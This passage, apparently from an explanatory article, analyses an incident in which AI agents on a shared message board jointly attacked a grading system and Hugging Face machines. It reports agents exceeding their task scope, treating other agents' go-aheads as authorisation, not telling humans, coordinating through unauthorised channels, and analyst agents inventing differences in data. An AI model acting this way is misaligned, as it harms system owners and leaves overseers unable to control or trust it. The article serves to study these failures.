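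The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out, and another that refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to take part in other ways. OpenAI quotes other agents that called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined.

The board's veto system occasionally enforced a limit. One agent wanted to email a real person to ask for access to some data, but thought this might count as manipulation and asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first obeyed. The agent that vetoed it nevertheless appears to have played a leading part in the attack.

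Other agents could also remove an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reported problems on the message board instead.

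### Shared incentives and helpful dispositions

Shared incentives explain much of what the agents worked on. Most wanted to pass a task they could not do, and a general solution would have helped them all. They also lost little by sharing a discovery. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn about or gain access to the grading system, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours.

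But incentives do not explain why agents contributed so freely. An agent could have worked only on its own task and used whatever the others posted, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice any such free-riding. Repeated play does not explain it either. Explicit trades were very rare, and agents took the greatest risks near the end of their runs, when nobody could repay them, which is the opposite of what backward induction predicts.

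A disposition to help peers would fill this gap, and it is consistent with the favours that models do for each other in controlled tests. Agents were very excited to discover the board, and some handed over their notes as their runs ended. One reasoned that its work would not benefit its own task but might save other agents time. The low count of 21 is weak evidence against such a disposition, since an agent that helps by default may not mention helping as a reason.

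Imitation probably also contributed. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues found, in which agents that would behave well alone follow a bad majority.

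The rapid rise does not prove imitation, however. The discovery made the attack look more promising just as others began to join. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and copies of a model may respond to the same news in the same way without imitating each other. To distinguish imitation from independent responses to the discovery, researchers could show new agents the discovery while hiding how many others had acted on it.

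### Training to work with other agents

OpenAI thinks that training is an important source of the agents' helpful disposition. It trains its models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. When it searched earlier training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without this tool had improvised their own channel. OpenAI believes that this behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where working with other agents helps.

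Training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. The model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier boards existed, so it may have learned directly that looking for other agents' notes was useful.

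The rise during training is good evidence that training reinforced the habit, but much weaker evidence about how the habit began. OpenAI could test this by training a similar model without the collaboration tool and seeing whether it still improvised channels. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the habit began, though one researcher told them that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated messages on the board as instructions.

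A LessWrong post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, argues that delegation alone cannot explain the sacrifices, because an ordinary subagent does not submit its own answer and so has no score to give up. The post proposes that OpenAI also trained agents on a shared group reward. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of tasks the group solves. One agent might give up a 20% chance of solving its own task to raise each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points. The group's expected total rises by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so training would encourage the sacrifice. The agent might later act the same way in a test where it no longer shares the reward.

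As support, the post cites an interview in which Cotra said some agents kept helping after solving their own tasks. It also notes that OpenAI used team rewards in earlier game-playing systems, but this shows only that OpenAI knows the method. The post itself calls its hypothesis "bold and narrow".

A commenter under the post offers a simpler explanation. If training rewards subagents for the orchestrator's success, they may learn to follow any instruction they encounter, without working out whether it helps the group. Agents' willingness to make sacrifices should then depend on pressure from recruiters, whereas under a group reward it should depend on how much they think the others will gain. The commenter finds examples of both. Many experiments that required a sacrifice followed a recruiter's request or an explicit go-ahead, but agents started the first wave themselves and gave altruistic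 reasons. Since OpenAI removed details of the model's training from the METR and Redwood report, outsiders can't easily decide between the two explanations.

Similar behaviour elsewhere suggests that OpenAI's particular training methods are not the whole explanation. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The UK's AI Security Institute has observed agents coordinating across separate runs, and the Nightingale Collective has reported another message board. However, other developers also train models to work in teams, so such training could still be a common cause.

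If OpenAI is right, the cooperation was partly a by-product of design, because OpenAI had taught the models a skill that they then used with unfamiliar agents working on other tasks. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which in effect specifies whom they should cooperate with as well as how.

### Investigating agents with agents

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, many running to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models on the board. These analyst agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, so they may have made the group look better coordinated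 or better intentioned than it was. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the analysts lying but are not confident that they would have noticed.

The findings about the number of messages and the signatures on them are much less exposed to this problem, because they come fairly directly from the board's records. The findings about the motives of the 100 agents depend on an AI system's reading of their reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check that reading carefully. Even a correct reading would show only the reasons that the agents wrote down, which may be rationalisations.

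The records are also slightly incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and the study covered events only up to 13 July.

OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. It chose the period studied and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators again when making some drafting and redaction decisions.

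Nobody can currently test the explanations on the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers can't use it either.
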